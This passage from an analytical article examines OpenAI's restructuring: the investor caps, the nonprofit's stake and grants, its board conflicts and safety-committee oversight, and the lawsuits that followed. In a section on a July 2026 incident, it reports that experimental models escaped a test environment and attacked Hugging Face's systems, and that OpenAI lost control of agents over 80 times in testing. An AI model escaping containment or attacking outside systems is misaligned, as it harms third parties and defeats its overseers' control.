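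Microsoft gained from the removal of its cap, as every capped investor did. It also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and any objection to the conversion.

### Could OpenAI have kept the caps?

OpenAI's main defense is that capped shares could not attract enough capital. It told Bonta in May 2025 that many potential investors in its recent rounds had declined to invest because of its structure. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that an OpenAI that couldn't become a normal company would be worth less to the nonprofit than 26% of one that could.

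If OpenAI eventually pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit's 26% stake gives it $260 billion. On Levine's estimate, it would have received the same amount under the caps from a company that paid out $532 billion. The caps would therefore have had to reduce OpenAI's eventual value by nearly half before the nonprofit was better off without them. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion, a reduction of about a fifth would be enough. OpenAI spends so much on computing power that a shortage of capital could plausibly do that much harm.

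Mowshowitz wrote that future investors might need uncapped shares, but that this was no reason to lift the caps on investments already made and hand past investors "hundreds of billions in value in exchange for nothing". He seems right about new investors, who have little reason to care whether Microsoft or a charity owns the rest of the company.

Existing investors, however, had more leverage than Mowshowitz allowed. He ridiculed the October 2024 investors' right to a refund, since nobody who had bought at a valuation under $200 billion would want their money back at $500 billion. But SoftBank could still have withheld up to $20 billion, and OpenAI could not convert without Microsoft's agreement. OpenAI's employees also held capped interests, and rivals were offering them ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up the caps mainly because the people whose returns were capped could hold up the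 deal. Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI might have let itself be put in "a stranglehold", though he did not think this excused the result.

It is difficult to tell how hard the nonprofit bargained. Its board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but almost all of its directors were also going to sit on the company's board. The states provided the outside check. The Delaware Department of Justice made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of the three aims of its review and had its own advisers, Moelis & Company, analyze the deal. Their analysis is the best evidence that the price was defensible, since Moelis was working for the state. But Delaware's announcement gives no valuation, so outsiders cannot check how Moelis weighed a small chance of enormous profits.

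California's decision not to object is weaker evidence that the price was fair. Under the memorandum with Attorney General Bonta, that decision relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit (¶22), and he relied solely on information and statements from OpenAI (¶28). The memorandum therefore records OpenAI's assurance about the price, not an independent finding.

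### Money the nonprofit can spend now

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the recapitalization gave it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Getting money earlier is a substantial benefit because, if AGI arrives within a few years, money for preparing society will do the most good before then, while the residual might have paid out only afterwards. Not For Private Gain (2026), which regretted the loss of the caps, also counted the chance to spend sooner as a benefit.

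The nonprofit's stake has grown in value on paper. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The second figure appears to be the value of the warrant. The total of $167 billion made the nonprofit the largest charity in the United States by assets. The sale of new shares in the 2026 funding round reduced its percentage of the company, but the company's valuation rose by more than enough to offset this. By September, Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion.

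The nonprofit has spent very little of this so far. It gave about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it to 208 community organizations (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025), for work such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans. In October 2025 it also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which covers protection against AI's risks, but it set no deadline. Mowshowitz thought this was enough to matter if spent soon, but much less impressive as an endowment spent over decades. He also expected a good deal of it to flow back to OpenAI through purchases of its services.

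The nonprofit's spending picked up in 2026. It made its first full-time hires in March and announced that it would spend at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Not For Private Gain pointed out that $1 billion is under 1% of the stake, whereas a private foundation would have to distribute 5% a year, or about $10 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that this rule does not apply because the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity. The 5% rate is still a fair benchmark for a charity that justified the exchange by its need for money before AGI. A new organization can't give away $10 billion well in its first year, and shares in a private company are hard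 to sell quickly. But if spending stays near its present level, the nonprofit will have given up much of its claim on returns in the distant future without gaining much in the near term.

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake, but has not said whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that if the shares came from the nonprofit, the charity would bear a cost that should fall on all the shareholders.

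### Could a court still undo the exchange?

Musk's lawsuit was the main attempt to reverse the restructuring. He accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), he asked the court to make Altman, Brockman and Microsoft return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, unwind the for-profit, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had not been specific enough to create a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also repeatedly cited the nonprofit's stake, by then worth roughly $200 billion.

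The court never decided whether the nonprofit had received a fair price. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his claims was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). An appeal would have to revive the case before any court could consider the $150 billion.

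The attorneys general could also challenge the exchange. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed all material facts, and Bonta reserved all his rights. He could act if OpenAI turned out to have misinformed the state about the value of the nonprofit's old claim.

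## Has the nonprofit used its control?

The nonprofit has delayed models at least twice, but there is no public case of it overruling the company. In October 2025, critics expected little more than this. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". Experts and advocates told CalMatters (2025) that the for-profit could end up "calling the shots" in many ways. Mowshowitz had a higher opinion of the written terms, but he expected strong pressures to weaken them and believed that Altman had in effect captured the board.

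The terms have held so far. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the nonprofit still had its Class N stock and that nobody had amended the company's certificate since the restructuring. It also found no sign that the company had bypassed the nonprofit on any of the six matters that need its approval. This is evidence against a rapid erosion of the nonprofit's powers, though ten months is a short time. It doesn't help much in judging whether Altman had captured the board, because a captured board could keep all its powers and not use them.

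### The committee's delays

The best evidence that the nonprofit has used its control comes from Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for more information before its final review, which also delayed models, and that the company had not pushed back.

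Kolter's sworn testimony shows that the committee does act, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee has existed since 2024, so one or both requests may predate the October 2025 agreements. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays the company could easily accept. A two-week delay to finish tests would be routine, but holding back a profitable model for months while competitors released theirs would be strong evidence of control.

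The informal delays may matter more than they seem. If the company knows the committee will ask for certain test results, it has a reason to run those tests early, so the committee may influence many releases without formally stopping any.

### Directors on both boards

By early September 2026 the nonprofit's board had grown to ten directors, and Kolter was still the only one without a seat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

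- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also OpenAI customers.

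EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed it about two months after the memorandum with California, while Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman personally owned shares in Cerebras. The coalition had already written to Attorney General Bonta about these holdings in May, calling them "evidence of self-dealing", according to ArcaMax. It argued that the holdings triggered OpenAI's disclosure policy and California's legal procedure for approving such transactions. The House Oversight Committee has also opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

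Most of these ties give directors a reason not to halt a model, though they don't prove that any director put private interests first. Customers want better models soon, and suppliers want OpenAI to keep buying, so a halt could cost several directors money outside OpenAI as well as hurting OpenAI itself. The company's board judges its own directors' independence, and because Altman is the only director from management, it can claim an independent majority under a narrow definition of independence.

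### Who does the overseeing?

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee's part-time directors oversee the company. The nonprofit's known hires work on grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. The committee may be borrowing staff from the company under ¶13 of the memorandum, but OpenAI has not published the agreement covering this. Any borrowed staff would have to examine their own employer's work.

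Taylor's testimony at the same trial suggests that the nonprofit's leaders see grants as its main job. When a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "does AI research and ensures safety".

Taylor was asked about research, and the agreements don't require the nonprofit to run its own laboratory. But they do make a committee of the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety, and Taylor, who chairs both boards, attributed that job to the company. The OpenAI Foundation gives a similar impression on its home page, which describes advancing the mission through three grant programs.

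### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano took the second nonprofit-only seat that the memorandum required. In the *OpenAI Report Card*, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition calls the appointment the "bare minimum", made "at the last minute", and suspects it was a public relations move during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices.

The complaint about timing is overstated, since the appointment came seven weeks before the deadline, but the complaint about numbers is stronger. The nonprofit now has 11 directors, so a majority is six. To replace the company's board, Christiano and Kolter would need votes from four of the other nine nonprofit directors, who all sit on that board and would possibly be voting for their own removal.

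Even so, an expert can be useful without a majority. Christiano owes no duty to the company's shareholders and can judge technical claims that a banker would have to take on trust. He can also put objections on the record, where the attorneys general could later find them. How much he achieves will depend on what the company shows him and whether he has staff to help him review it.

### The Hugging Face incident

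In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

OpenAI had warnings as early as May, when staff noticed unusual behavior. In late June the people responding to it linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After a server crash in early July, the company made repairs and resumed this kind of testing within days. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this. After the incident, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company also paused some work on its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter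 security requirements. It is unclear whether the committee had a part in that decision.

The committee could not use its best-known power, halting a release, because the models were still in testing. But its remit also covers safety practices in "model development", which includes testing. If the committee didn't know about the warnings, the company's reporting to it failed. If it did, it either misjudged the danger or could not get changes made in time.

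The incident is weaker evidence that the company broke the rule requiring its directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. That rule concerns directors' reasons, but employees made the known decisions, and they may have been careless rather than greedy. Showing a breach would require evidence that directors knowingly accepted the risk for commercial reasons.

OpenAI's written procedures also lagged behind the new structure. As of early September, the company had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. The document therefore did not mention that the committee belongs to the nonprofit or that the committee can require the company to reduce a risk. By then, OpenAI had designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, a level for which the framework promised new safeguards in advance. The company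 said in August that it would update the document. Not For Private Gain objected that the update should have come before a serious incident, not in response to one.

### Two assessments of the first year

In the same September report, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements.

| Status | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N control; unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the committee's power to require mitigations |
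| Presumed compliant | 8 | Includes the committee's approval right, the nonprofit's consent to major changes, directors' training and regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the company's board |
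| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual mission report |

Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two open items. The largest group is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that the signatories saw no sign of a breach in matters that OpenAI keeps private. Most of the definite passes concern things outsiders can check, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters. The three possible failures all concern whether the nonprofit can act independently of the company or whether safety comes first at the company. OpenAI has therefore done best on the formal commitments, and its record is most doubtful where control depends on how people behave.

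EyesOnOpenAI reached a harsher verdict a month later in its *OpenAI Report Card*. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on control "but not the intent", and criticized the company for removing safety from its mission and dissolving four safety teams. The report's summary places all four closures after the restructuring, but its details spread them over roughly two years, so some must have come earlier.

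### Did the mission change?

The two groups described the mission differently because they were looking at different documents. Not For Private Gain marked OpenAI compliant because the mission had not changed, while EyesOnOpenAI wrote that OpenAI had "quietly dropped" safety from it.

The nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted it in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. The wording was the same as OpenAI's mission statement today, with no mention of safety.

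The wording that changed is in Form 990, the annual return that a tax-exempt organization files with the Internal Revenue Service. The form asks for a description of the organization's mission, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) documents OpenAI's many revisions. The programmer Simon Willison also compared the versions and found that OpenAI added "safely" in 2022. In the form for 2024, released in November 2025, OpenAI replaced the whole description with the sentence about benefiting all of humanity. It dropped "safely", a promise to develop "safe AI technology", and a statement that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

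OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI now ranked profit above safety. He also argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentioned it. That worry is probably misplaced legally, because the restructuring added a separate rule on safety decisions to the company's certificate. As a sign of OpenAI's priorities, the removal of the phrase about financial return is at least as interesting as the removal of "safely", since it happened just as the company lifted the caps on investors' profits.

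### The missing annual report

The company's first public report on its progress toward the mission was due around late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September and does not appear to have done so since. Ebrahim writes in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that every public benefit corporation must issue an annual public report, but Delaware's statute requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. The two states would therefore be responsible for enforcing the stricter duty in their agreements.

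A good report could answer many of the questions above. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to define "safety and security", describe when and how the committee had used its authority, and give figures for the committee's staff and funding. It also asked how the company had kept the committee informed of incidents, and whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers. OpenAI could answer most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

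### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the state's public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, because its culture put growth ahead of safety.

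Neither ground is a claim for breach of the 2025 memorandum, and the complaint's introduction does not mention that document. The introduction also refers to both defendants as "OpenAI" and does not describe what the nonprofit's board did or failed to do. Bonta may have thought these claims would be easier to prove. Under the memorandum he might have to show what directors had in mind when they made safety decisions, whereas a nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public. The Unfair Competition Law also provides for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, though any penalty on the nonprofit would come out of charitable money. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

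According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If his account is accurate, the regular meetings that the restructuring memorandum requires did not give the state the information it needed.

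OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Other laboratories have had similar incidents. Not For Private Gain mentions cases at Anthropic and Meta but considers OpenAI's the most serious. None of this would excuse the nonprofit's board, which took on a duty of oversight that ordinary corporate boards do not have.

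### What would a stock market listing change?

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing, and its finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Bracy wrote that the nonprofit would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public.

A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The public would buy ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would keep its Class N stock unless its board agreed to give it up or change its terms. But banks or large investors might ask the board to do so as a condition of supporting the sale.

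Dilution would have a smaller effect. Not For Private Gain calculated that the 2026 funding round may have reduced the nonprofit's stake from 26% to about 22%. If each ordinary share carries one vote, removing a director would now require the votes of about 86% of the shares the nonprofit doesn't hold, compared with 90% before. That figure could fall to 67% if the nonprofit sold its entire stake.

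If OpenAI went public, more shareholders could also sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private PBC need at least 2% of its shares to sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion. Once a PBC is listed, $2 million in shares is enough. Some investors might sue to defend the mission, but others could sue because they think directors sacrificed too much profit. Investors suing over profit would have a weak case if directors had halted a release, because the company's certificate requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in that decision. They would have a better case in disputes about prices or partnerships.

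Public trading would also put informal pressure on the committee. If it stopped a major release, the share price could fall within minutes, and employees who could easily sell their shares would feel the loss immediately. In 2023 the prospect of losing money gave staff a reason to side with Altman against the board, even though their interests in the company were much harder to sell.

A listing could also make OpenAI more open, since it would have to describe its governance and its directors' business dealings to investors. EyesOnOpenAI asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. The coalition also asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to examine whether its board structure provides independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm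 that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing. Investors cannot judge how secure the committee's approval right is until OpenAI publishes that contract.
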